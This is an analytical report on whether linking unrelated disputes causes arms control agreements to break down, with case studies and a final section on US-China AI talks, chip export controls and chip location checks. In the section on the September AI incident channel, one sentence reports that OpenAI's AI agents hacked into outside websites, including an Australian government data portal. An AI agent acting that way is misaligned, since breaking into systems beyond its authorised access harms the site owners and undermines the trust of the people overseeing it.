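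A countermeasure need not concern the same subject as the breach. The International Law Commission (2001) explained in its commentary that an injured state may have no matching obligation to withhold, perhaps because it has already performed its side of the bargain. Sometimes a matching response would also be indefensible, as when the original breach is an abuse of human rights. So if state A unlawfully seized B's property, B could in principle stop sending A data due under an arms treaty, within these limits:

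- A must have breached an obligation owed to B. If B is wrong about this, it becomes a lawbreaker itself. The commission warned that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril".
- The aim must be to make A comply or repair the damage, not to punish it.
- B must first ask A to comply, and must offer to negotiate.
- The response must be commensurate with the injury.
- B must choose measures it can reverse, as far as possible, and end them once A complies.

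The requirement of proportionality discourages linkage but does not forbid it. The commission thought that a response was more likely to be proportionate if it concerned the same obligation or a closely related one. It cited a 1978 arbitration between France and the United States. France had stopped Pan Am from switching passengers to a smaller plane in London on the way to Paris, and the United States had responded by moving to bar some Air France flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal accepted the American response. A state would find it harder to justify hiding the location of its nuclear missiles as a proportionate response to a frozen bank account.

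The draft requires countermeasures to be reversible only "as far as possible". During the International Law Commission's debate, one member, Maurice Kamto, regretted this wording because it implied that some countermeasures could make it impossible to resume performance. In arms control, if B withholds data, it can send them later, but A will still have gone months without being able to see B's forces. A treaty can also rule out countermeasures by forbidding parties to suspend an obligation under any circumstances.

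Most sanctions do not need to be justified as countermeasures. A government that has made no promise to trade with a country may stop trading with it for any reason. Lawyers call such an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion. Because the target has suffered no legal wrong, it cannot respond with a countermeasure. To justify suspending New START as a countermeasure, Russia would therefore have needed to show that some Western sanctions broke obligations owed to it. Its strongest example was perhaps the freezing of its central bank's reserves, since international law gives state property some immunity. Western governments could have replied that they were responding to aggression against Ukraine, but the International Law Commission left open whether states other than the victim may take countermeasures. Russia did not rest its case on the law of countermeasures, which would have required it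 to tie the suspension to particular unlawful sanctions rather than to American hostility as a whole.

The United States described its 2023 response as countermeasures, and the U.S. State Department said it had told Russia about them in advance. Washington could have invoked Article 60 to suspend the treaty, but a senior official quoted in *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* said countermeasures made this unnecessary. Suspension would have released the United States from its obligations, while countermeasures left them in place and only excused it for temporarily not performing some of them.

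The American legal position was fairly strong because the steps closely matched what Russia had withheld and Washington kept to the limits. But it depended on Russia's suspension being invalid. If Russia had been right about the launchers, it would have been entitled to suspend, and the United States would have had less to respond to. National Security Adviser Sullivan also went beyond the law of countermeasures when he justified the steps as keeping Russia from benefiting from a treaty it refused to follow. That is a reasonable aim in arms control, but a lawful countermeasure must aim to bring the other side back into compliance.

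### American laws that require linkage

International law mostly limits what a government may withhold, but the government's own domestic law can also limit what it may offer. An American president who wants to trade sanctions relief for disarmament often needs Congress to change a law, or has to certify that the other country has met conditions that may have little to do with the agreement.

The best-known example is the Jackson-Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974, named after Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik. It denied normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration, and Jackson's main concern was Soviet Jews. Nixon had promised the Soviet Union normal tariffs in a trade agreement of October 1972, five months after SALT I. Under the amendment, the president could grant those tariffs only through a waiver, which required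 assurances about emigration and was open to review by Congress every year. Soviet leaders rejected the trade agreement in January 1975, days after the amendment became law. They also resented a new ceiling of $300 million on loans from the US Export-Import Bank.

Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union fell from about 35,000 people in 1973 to 13,000 in 1975, then rose to 51,000 in 1979, so it may have depended more on overall US-Soviet relations than on the Jackson-Vanik amendment. The Clinton administration found in 1994 that Russia fully met the amendment's emigration requirement, but Congress did not exempt Russia permanently until December 2012. The act that granted the exemption also imposed sanctions on Russian officials over the death in custody of Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser who had exposed a fraud.

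Congress also attached conditions to spending that directly served American security. Under the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, begun in 1991, the United States paid to dismantle former Soviet weapons. The president had to certify each year that a recipient was committed to, among other things, complying with arms control agreements, avoiding excessive military modernisation and respecting human rights. Clinton's administration certified Russia despite its war in Chechnya. In 2002 George W. Bush's administration declined to, because it doubted that Russia was being open about chemical and biological weapons. New projects stalled for months until Congress let the president waive the conditions, which it repealed in 2007. The arms control condition was substantive linkage, but it still delayed the destruction of weapons that the United States wanted to destroy.

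The Chemical and Biological Weapons Control and Warfare Elimination Act of 1991 requires sanctions on any government that the president finds has used such weapons. The first set cuts off most aid, arms sales and sensitive exports. A second set must follow after three months unless the government stops using the weapons, promises not to use them again and allows inspections. The United States applied the law to Russia in August 2018, after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England that March. The second set came a year later, although the law called for it in November 2018, so officials had some room to delay.

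Presidents have less room to promise an end to these sanctions. A president can lift them only after a year, and must certify, among other things, that the offending government is compensating its victims. Russia denies poisoning Skripal and is unlikely to pay. A president who wanted to trade relief for limits on missiles would have to waive the sanctions by certifying that this was essential to national security. Sanctions under the same law took effect against North Korea on 5 March 2018, over the murder of Kim Jong Un's half-brother with a nerve agent. Three days later, Trump agreed to meet Kim for talks on nuclear weapons.

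The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 gave Congress time to block the JCPOA before sanctions relief began. President Obama had to submit the agreement for review and could not ease sanctions imposed by law for up to 60 days. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution of disapproval, two fewer than needed. An earlier draft of the act would have made the president certify that Iran was not supporting terrorism against Americans. Senators removed that condition after the administration objected that it would sink the deal.

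The law still required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that continued relief was both proportionate to Iran's steps and vital to American security. The judgement about relief let Trump refuse certification in October 2017 without showing that Iran had broken the limits. His refusal gave Congress 60 days to restore sanctions by a simple majority, but Congress did not act. Relief also depended on waivers that the president had to keep renewing, because Obama had not persuaded Congress to repeal the main sanctions laws. One waiver was due for renewal on 12 May 2018, four days after Trump left the deal.

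Such laws support Pauly's point that what makes a threat of sanctions more believable can make the promise of relief less believable. The review act covers any later nuclear agreement with Iran, whatever its form, so a successor to the JCPOA would go through the same procedure.

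## Whether linkage causes treaties to break down

Laws such as the Iran review act allow unrelated disputes to affect an agreement, but they don't force it to end. Trump had renewed the sanctions waivers before May 2018 and could have done so again. The claim that linkage ended the Iran deal, or any other agreement, implies that the agreement would have lasted longer if governments had kept other disputes out of it. Showing that a dispute and a breakdown happened at about the same time isn't enough to prove this.

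### Why the cause is hard to identify

Hostile governments are more likely both to link issues and to break agreements. Suppose there are 100 agreements, half between friends and half between enemies (the numbers are invented). With or without linkage, agreements between friends fail 10% of the time and agreements between enemies fail 50% of the time. Governments link issues in 10 of the friendly cases and 40 of the hostile ones. Of the 50 agreements with linkage, 21 fail, compared with 9 of the 50 without it. An observer who ignored the state of relations would wrongly conclude that linkage more than doubles the risk of failure.

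Governments also misstate their reasons. They may find it easier to blame a foreign war or an arms sale than to admit that a treaty has become inconvenient or that a president lacks the votes for it. Conversely, a government angry about a war may cite a technical violation because that is a stronger legal ground for complaint.

Agreements and negotiations that survive an unrelated dispute get less attention than those that don't, and a list of breakdowns would leave them out. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Reagan condemned the attack but sent his negotiators back to Geneva days later for talks on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet delegation walked out that November, when the United States began deploying such missiles in Western Europe, the issue under negotiation. American and Russian inspectors also kept visiting each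 other's bases under New START for six years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, until the pandemic stopped them.

### Four tests

Four questions help to separate linkage from other causes:

- Timing: did the breakdown follow the outside dispute, or was the agreement already failing? American support for SALT II had been falling for months before the invasion of Afghanistan.
- Private and public reasons: did leaders say the same thing to one another as they said in public, and did they act on it? Recordings of Saddam's meetings show that he really did stop expecting sanctions relief.
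- Rival causes: what else could explain the decision, such as a violation, a change of government or a new weapon?
- Failure anyway: would the agreement have broken down at about the same time without the outside dispute? START II probably would have, because of missile defence.

Timing is the easiest of these to check, but also the easiest to misread, because a government may act just after a quarrel whether it is sincerely outraged or looking for an excuse. Its behavior once the grievance is resolved can help show which. North Korea shut down its reactor within weeks of getting its $25 million back, so the money had probably been a real obstacle. Private records are better evidence, but governments often keep them closed for decades, and there are few for the disputes since 2014. Any judgment about whether an agreement would have failed anyway is partly a guess.

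### Trade offers and alliances

Statistical studies can reduce confounding by comparing similar negotiations with and without linkage. The most direct studies of this kind are about military alliances.

Lists of treaties leave out negotiations that failed, so they cannot show whether linkage improved the odds of success. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) used diplomatic histories to add data on failed alliance talks in Europe. He matched talks that included an offer of trade cooperation with similar talks that didn't. Between 1860 and 1945, a trade offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. But historians may have failed to record some offers made in unsuccessful talks, which would make linkage look more successful than it was. After allowing for this, Poast put the largest possible effect at 23 points.

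By contrast, a follow-up analysis of 1815 to 1859 found that trade offers lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points. One explanation is that European governments did not much value free trade until Britain and France signed a major trade treaty in 1860, and many suspected Britain of promoting it for selfish reasons. Some of the early offers were also unattractive. In 1816 Spain asked for British help against rebels in its colonies, but refused when Britain demanded in return that it open those colonies to trade.

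Both estimates rest on very few cases. The full data cover 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945, of which 181 ended in agreement. Only 20 included any economic offer, and only 12 of those offers concerned trade. Reclassifying a few negotiations could change either result. The rarity of such offers fits Morrow's argument that governments hesitate to make them for fear of looking weak.

Linkage may also help alliances last. Brett Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun found in 2007 that states were less likely to violate alliances that included cooperation on other matters. But linkage was not the focus of their study, and they did not test whether it caused the difference. States that trust each other may both add trade terms and keep their promises. Later work on buffer states, which lie between two rivals and are especially likely to be invaded, addresses this problem a little better. Buffer states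 whose alliances had trade provisions were invaded less often, and their allies broke fewer commitments, than those whose alliances had none. This is a demanding test because allies have strong reasons to abandon a buffer state, but the allies that added trade terms may still have been more committed from the start.

The follow-up paper argued that if linkage works when a state's survival is at stake, it should work in most other negotiations. Applying the alliance findings to arms control is harder than that suggests, because allies want each other to be strong, so trade that makes a partner richer has a second benefit. Rivals fear that trade will pay for the other side's weapons. The alliance studies also measure benefits that governments offered or wrote into a treaty. They support the idea that a tariff cut could help persuade a rival to accept a missile cap, but they do not show what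 happens when a government threatens to abandon a missile cap because of a war.

### What follows a withdrawal

Other researchers have studied whether leaving a treaty damages cooperation on other issues. This reverses the usual question about linkage, but it is relevant to the suspicion that withdrawals merely reflect relations that had already gone bad.

Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* (2023) uses United Nations records of treaties with three or more parties. After a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7% to 8% fewer of that state's other treaties than comparable outsiders did. A working-paper version gives an average of 7.9% over seven years, or about 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368 for a typical treaty with 25 members.

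The data run from 1945 to 2010 and include 2,579 treaties. Because one exit can prompt others, Schmidt studied only the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave on its own. Before the exit, the treaty's other members and non-members were joining treaties with that state at similar rates. Afterwards, only the members cut back. If the withdrawals had reflected a long decline in relations, the members should have started cutting back earlier. A sudden crisis that caused both the exit and the loss of cooperation would be harder to rule out.

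In Schmidt's study, leaving a security or economic treaty reduced cooperation in other areas too, while leaving a human rights or environmental treaty did not. The evidence is thin for arms control, since only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties. The study also excludes treaties between two states, such as SALT, the ABM Treaty and New START, and its records omit states that stop complying without formally leaving. It gives reason to expect that leaving a treaty will reduce cooperation in other areas, but it does not show that disputes in other areas cause states to leave treaties.

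Unlike an agreement between two states, an agreement with many members can survive a departure. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals generally do not cause international organisations to collapse, although the departure of a founding member can hasten the end. The United States and Russia have both left the Open Skies Treaty, but it remains in force among more than 30 other members, which still carry out flights.

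### Comparisons of arms control agreements

There are too few arms control agreements for most statistical methods, so some researchers use qualitative comparative analysis. They record whether a few conditions were present in each case, then look for combinations that regularly go with success or failure.

One such analysis covers 24 American decisions to join, reject or leave arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021. Fifteen supported a treaty and nine went against one. The conditions were a Republican president, a strong conservative bloc in the Senate, a treaty that seemed to bind the United States more than its rivals, and a date after the Cold War. Decisions against a treaty came from two combinations:

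- a Republican president and a strong conservative bloc in the Senate
- a Democratic president and a treaty that lacked reciprocity, meaning that others were not equally bound or were not complying

These, together with two combinations that led to support, account for 21 of the 24 decisions. None of the conditions involves outside disputes, so American party politics seems able to explain most of the record without them.

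SALT II shows why that conclusion is premature. The analysis classes the treaty as lacking reciprocity, apparently in part because Americans saw the invasion of Afghanistan as a breach of its spirit. The invasion was an outside dispute, so the analysis has counted linkage as a lack of reciprocity. The 24 cases also leave out the Iran deal, which was not a formal treaty, and all the years in which a president was angry with Moscow but stayed in a treaty.

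A similar analysis covers 22 agreements on conventional forces in Europe since the First World War. It rates 13 as full successes, five as partial successes and four as failures. Eight of the 15 agreements that involved rivalry between great powers were still full successes, compared with five of the seven that did not. Bad relations alone are therefore a poor predictor of breakdown.

The agreements most likely to fail combined a great-power rivalry with national limits on weapons, and had neither a demilitarised zone nor an outside body with real authority to implement them. They were the London naval treaties of the 1930s, the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, the INF Treaty and the CFE Treaty. A plausible reason is that fixed limits go out of date as alliances and technology change. But the INF Treaty is a weaker example of failure, because it lasted 31 years and scored 0.6 out of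 1 for success in the same analysis.

This analysis does not measure linkage either, and it judges success partly by whether the parties later went to war, so a war over something else can count as a failure of arms control. Its most interesting result is that it rates the agreements that ended fighting in Kosovo in 1999 and Georgia in 2008 as successes and the one that ended fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2015 as a failure, although all three had the same four features. Russia cared more about Ukraine than about the terms of its ceasefire there. How much a government wants to win the underlying dispute may matter more than how the agreement is designed.

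A 2022 study of American and Russian nuclear arms control agreements from 1972 to 2021 considers three influences: whether both governments were willing to shield arms control from other disruptions, whether it had support in both American parties, and whether the two countries could manage new missiles and missile defences. Every agreement faced political disruption, and many survived. No single influence explains the outcomes, and successful agreements needed all three. After 2001, the two governments shielded their limits on long-range weapons but no longer shielded those on missile defence or intermediate-range missiles.

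Willingness to shield is hard to observe separately from the result, which weakens this approach. When an agreement survived a crisis, its survival is much of the evidence that both governments were willing to protect it, so the explanation is close to the claim that agreements last when governments want them to. The study also counts tolerance of treaty violations as shielding. It therefore classes the ends of the ABM and INF treaties as failures to shield, although the main disputes in both cases were about the weapons those treaties controlled.

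### The end of the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty barred each side from defending its whole territory against long-range missiles. On 13 December 2001 George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. He said the treaty prevented his government from protecting Americans against missiles fired by terrorists or hostile states such as North Korea.

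The ABM Treaty ended even though no outside dispute was pushing the United States and Russia apart. Relations were unusually good when the United States withdrew. Putin was supporting the American campaign in Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September. He called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. In May 2002 he and Bush signed a new treaty to cut deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 on each side.

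There is little reason to doubt the stated motive. Conservative Republicans had wanted to end the treaty since the 1980s so that the United States could build missile defences, and by the end of 2004 it had placed its first interceptors in silos in Alaska. Clinton had also wanted a national missile defence, but he tried to amend the treaty to permit one, which Russia opposed. Bush could be less patient because a decade of economic decline had left Russia with few ways to retaliate. Separating arms control from other disputes would not have saved the treaty, because the disagreement was about its central rule.

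The analysis of 24 American decisions cannot explain the ABM withdrawal, because the withdrawal looks the same on the analysis's four conditions as the decisions to join START in 1991 and the new treaty of 2002. The difference was in the treaties' content, since START and the 2002 treaty left the United States free to build the defences Bush wanted.

### The end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Senate approved it in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5, although Soviet troops had only just begun to leave Afghanistan and the same war had stopped the debate on SALT II. The INF Treaty was popular, a conservative president wanted it, and it favoured the United States by requiring the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles.

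In July 2014, four months after Russia annexed Crimea, the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The order of events suggests that the accusation was not a response to events in Ukraine. American officials had concerns about a Russian test as early as 2008 and raised the matter privately with Moscow in 2013. Worse relations may have made it easier for the administration to make its existing complaint public.

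Russia denied the violation and said the missile's range was below the limit. It also argued that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, a claim the United States rejected. NATO's members came to share the American judgement about the Russian missile. Both disputes were about compliance and concerned weapons the treaty covered.

Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019. He complained about the Russian violation and also about China, which had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the kind it banned. The complaint about China was substantive linkage, because the American objection was that the treaty stopped the United States from matching Chinese missiles, not that China had misbehaved over trade or human rights.

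The Obama administration faced the same violation and stayed in the treaty, so the violation alone does not explain the exit. By 2018 Russia had moved from testing the missile to deploying it, which strengthened the case for leaving. The change of president also mattered. *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* reports that 73% of Republicans supported the withdrawal and 74% of Democrats opposed it. A Democratic president would probably have kept trying to bring Russia back into compliance, though it is doubtful this would have worked.

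### Grading the main cases

The table below grades an outside dispute as a main cause if the agreement or talks would probably have continued for some years without it. It is a contributor if it made a breakdown more likely or brought it forward, even though other causes might have been enough. It is a pretext if the government would probably have acted the same way without it. The grades include spillover because it is hard to distinguish from deliberate linkage.

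Some of these judgements are close. If NATO members had ratified the Adapted CFE Treaty, it would probably have taken effect in the mid-2000s, but it might have collapsed in 2014 or 2022. The issue they linked to ratification, Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova, was also partly related to the treaty's own subject.

For New START, the effects of the war and the travel restrictions need to be assessed separately, because lifting the restrictions probably would not have persuaded Russia to resume participation in 2023. Iran is the most difficult case because Trump objected to both the deal's nuclear terms and Iran's behaviour elsewhere, and either objection might have been enough to make him withdraw.

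| Case | Timing | Private and public reasons | Rival causes | Failure anyway? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II, never ratified | Debate stopped days after the invasion, but support was already falling | Carter still wanted the treaty, but delay spared him a possible defeat | Weak Senate support | Probably | Contributor |
| START II, never in force | Two votes postponed just after bombing campaigns | Protest suited deputies who already disliked the treaty | Missile defence | Yes | Contributor to the delay only |
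| Adapted CFE Treaty, never in force | NATO's condition came years before Russia's suspension | NATO's stated condition stayed much the same after 2002 | NATO enlargement, planned American bases | Perhaps in 2014 or 2022 | Main cause |
| New START, suspended in 2023 | Inspections refused six months into the war | Russia cited travel first, then American policy on Ukraine | Launcher dispute, military secrecy | No, but it was due to expire in 2026 | War: main cause. Travel sanctions: mostly pretext |
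| Open Skies, American exit in 2020 | The dispute over Georgia's regions was ten years old | Satellites made the flights less valuable to Washington | Kaliningrad limits, Republican opposition | Probably | Contributor |
| Iraq, inspections ended in 1998 | Saddam had lost hope of relief by 1995 | Recordings largely match Iraq's public complaint | Iraqi concealment | Uncertain | Contributor |
| North Korea, boycott of talks from 2005 | Began soon after the action against the bank and ended after a deal on the money | Its conduct matched its demand | Dispute over a reactor | The boycott, no. The talks, probably | Main cause of the boycott, not of the final collapse |
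| Iran deal, American exit in 2018 | Opposition was older than the deal | Nuclear objections seem to have been sincere | Expiring limits, party politics | Possibly, by 2031 | Contributor |
| American talks with China, halted in 2024 | Followed a series of arms sales to Taiwan | China still refused limits when a large sale was on hold | Much larger American and Russian arsenals | Probably | Mostly pretext |
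| ABM Treaty, American exit in 2002 | Relations were good | Stated reason matched a long-held aim | Missile defence, Russian weakness | Yes | Little or no role |
| INF Treaty, American exit in 2019 | Concerns about the missile came before Crimea | Complaint made privately before publicly | Russian violation, Chinese missiles, party politics | Probably | Little or no role |

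## How trade, chips and Taiwan reach into AI diplomacy

Missiles and warheads have almost no civilian market, so the treaties that limited them barely affected trade. An agreement to limit AI would have to deal with advanced chips. Companies buy these chips in huge numbers, and the United States restricts their sale to China. The two governments have kept talking about AI risk through several disputes over chips, but so far the talks have required very little of either side.

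### What a compute limit would count

A compute limit caps the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inspectors would have to estimate this amount from the number of chips, the speed of each, the share of that speed the training run achieved, and how long the run lasted, because they can't observe the arithmetic directly. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves 40% of that. The run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To check such a figure, another government needs to know how many chips the company has and where they are.

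American export control officials want much the same information to find chips smuggled into China. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The same shipment can therefore be an ordinary sale, a possible breach of those controls and an addition to the total that a compute limit would have to count.

The company TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan for Nvidia and other American designers, though it has begun making some in Arizona. Taiwan also helps enforce the American controls. TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for many Chinese customers in November 2024, under American pressure, and in June 2025 Taiwan's government put the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list. Chips would be easiest to count at the factory, but that would require help from Taiwan's authorities,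 and China would probably refuse any arrangement that treated them as a government. A blockade or war over the island would also cut off chips that the United States and China had both planned on having.

### Security measure or containment

The United States defends the controls on the grounds that the same chip can train a shopping assistant or a system that finds weaknesses in power grids. A ban on sales to the Chinese army alone would be easy to evade, because civilian buyers could resell or rent the chips to it. When the US Commerce Department introduced the controls in 2022, it said China was using advanced computing for military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, and for surveillance.

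Chinese companies then began renting computing power in other countries. A rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to stop this, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. American suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that let Chinese companies use more computing power than about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips provide. They also need licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that week that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

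Chinese officials call the chip export controls containment. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), said the United States was stretching the concept of national security to suppress China's high-tech industries and interfering in China's trade with other countries. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from American officials. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, which is a reason to hold back a whole industry.

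The 2026 threshold also covers projects much smaller than the largest ones. At the speed in the example above, 330 chips would take more than eight years to finish the run that 10,000 chips complete in 100 days. Even if the 330 chips were three times as fast, they would take nearly three years. American officials could reply that a Chinese company might rent from many data centres at once.

The Trump administration weakened the security case for limiting chip sales to China by charging for exceptions, since a payment to the Treasury does not reduce any danger a chip poses in Chinese hands. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from selling China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier limits. That December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25%. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also argued that selling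 chips to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology.

The security concern is still real, and any control on general-purpose chips that slowed China's military would also slow its economy. But the two governments have reason to define the issue differently. China sees the controls as already part of any negotiation over joint AI limits, because the rival proposing those limits is also restricting its access to chips. The United States considers the controls a national measure that it would need with or without an agreement.

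### Geneva and Lima in 2024

This disagreement was already visible at the first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks when they met in California in November 2023. American participants say the Chinese side turned from AI risk to export controls.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry said the two sides had discussed AI's risks and global governance, and called the exchange in-depth, professional and constructive. It added that China had stated its stern position on American "restrictions and suppression" in AI. Both governments agree that China brought up the controls, but the ministry did not suggest that they dominated the meeting. The American delegation also complained about China's misuse of AI.

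China's complaint was related to the subject of the talks, so this was closer to substantive linkage than tactical linkage. The complaint would also have been convenient for a delegation that did not want to discuss its own most advanced systems. China is not known to have made further talks conditional on relief from the controls, but no second round took place while Biden was president.

China halted its nuclear talks with the United States two months later over arms sales to Taiwan. Even so, when Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* describes this agreement as the forerunner of what Trump and Xi discussed two years later.

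The Lima statement was easy to keep separate from the trade dispute because it required no inspections, no data about chips and probably no change in either country's plans. On 2 December 2024, about two weeks later, the United States extended its export controls to the fast memory that AI chips need and restricted sales to about 140 more companies. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers use, but it left the nuclear statement in place.

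### Chips for rare earths

In 2025 the United States and China began easing export controls in return for relief from each other's. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, drones and missiles. In April, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them, and American factories soon ran short. In late May the United States restricted sales of chip design software to China. In June, negotiators in London agreed to ease both sets of controls, and the United States lifted the software restrictions in early July.

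The H20 followed the same course. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April, then said in July that it would allow sales again. Lutnick, a member of the American cabinet, said this was part of the agreement on rare-earth magnets. He was therefore describing a chip control as something the government had traded for minerals, although the government had justified it on security grounds.

China had good reason to conclude that restricting mineral exports could get the United States to loosen chip controls. In October 2025, China announced much broader restrictions on rare earths, ten days after the United States had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. On 30 October, in Busan, South Korea, Trump and Xi agreed to a truce that suspended both measures for a year.

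This is the clearest documented case of linkage, but neither government was bargaining over AI safety. It matters to AI diplomacy because it made computing hardware a source of leverage before any agreement depended on counting that hardware.

### Location checks and alleged backdoors

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to include a way of checking their location. Sellers would have to report signs that a chip had gone somewhere it shouldn't. The White House's AI plan that July also recommended exploring location checks. One method works as follows:

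1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends it back.
3. The server times the round trip. A signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away.

A dishonest owner can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai would take at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. If a buyer had promised to keep its chips in Singapore, a slow reply would not prove smuggling, but repeated slow replies would justify an inspection.

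On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and its security chief argued that building them in would help hackers.

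A location check reports where a chip is without giving an outsider control over it, as a remote shutdown would. But the manufacturer supplies the secret key and the software that uses it, and a buyer cannot easily confirm that the software does nothing else. Cotton's bill also asked officials to study further security features, so a Chinese official could reasonably wonder what would come next. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers.

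China also had a commercial reason to complain about security. The summons came about two weeks after the United States agreed to let H20 sales resume, when Chinese chipmakers stood to lose customers to Nvidia. In August Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. The pattern has continued. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build up its own suppliers. The security complaint may have been a pretext for this policy, but a government that really feared a backdoor would also want its companies to buy domestic chips.

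The same location check could help verify a compute limit. New START's inspections were mutual, and an inspector could not disable a missile. Under the American proposal, only Washington and its exporters would learn where the chips were, and Washington could use that information to cut off future supplies. If China first encounters location checks as a way to enforce export controls, it will have reason to distrust them in a treaty. But export controls have also given American companies a reason to build the tools needed to verify a compute limit. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed optional software that could show where its chips were.

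### From Beijing to Washington

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026) that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into Chinese advances and weaknesses. If they are right, calling off the talks to punish China over an unrelated dispute would deprive the United States of information it could not easily get in other ways.

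China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the first round of AI talks took place in the United States in September, during trade consultations. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade talks, also led this round. Reports called it the first AI dialogue, leaving out the earlier talks in Geneva.

In late September, as Xi's visit to Washington ended, the US and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. A practical reason for the channel was OpenAI's admission that its AI agents had hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it was unclear how either country could assure the other that a similar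 incident between them wasn't deliberate.

The announcement did not define an incident or specify what each side would have to report. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account affiliated with Chinese state television, listed aims for the next round that would fill some of these gaps. The list, which did not mention chips, included a common way of grading risks and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government fails to report one.

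Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes the AI channel as one part of an eight-point consensus that also covered tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and a two-month extension of the trade truce. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House list also included opposition to tolls on international waterways and a statement that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon. The two governments were still discussing American complaints about shortages of Chinese rare earths.

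### The November chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

The new rule on rented computing power came out three days before Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent was involved in both the meeting and the rule, whose drafting his department had helped direct. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus the leaders had reached and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A Bloomberg article, published in The Straits Times as *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, suggested that the dispute might now affect the AI talks.

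American domestic politics may explain the timing of the rule better than any plan to gain leverage in the AI talks.

China went ahead with the meeting, where Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that China's account of the meeting did not mention the chip controls. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thought China needed Trump's goodwill to stop further controls. If she is right, China kept the AI talks apart from the chip dispute partly because it hoped good relations would help in that dispute. This restraint could end if the controls kept tightening anyway.

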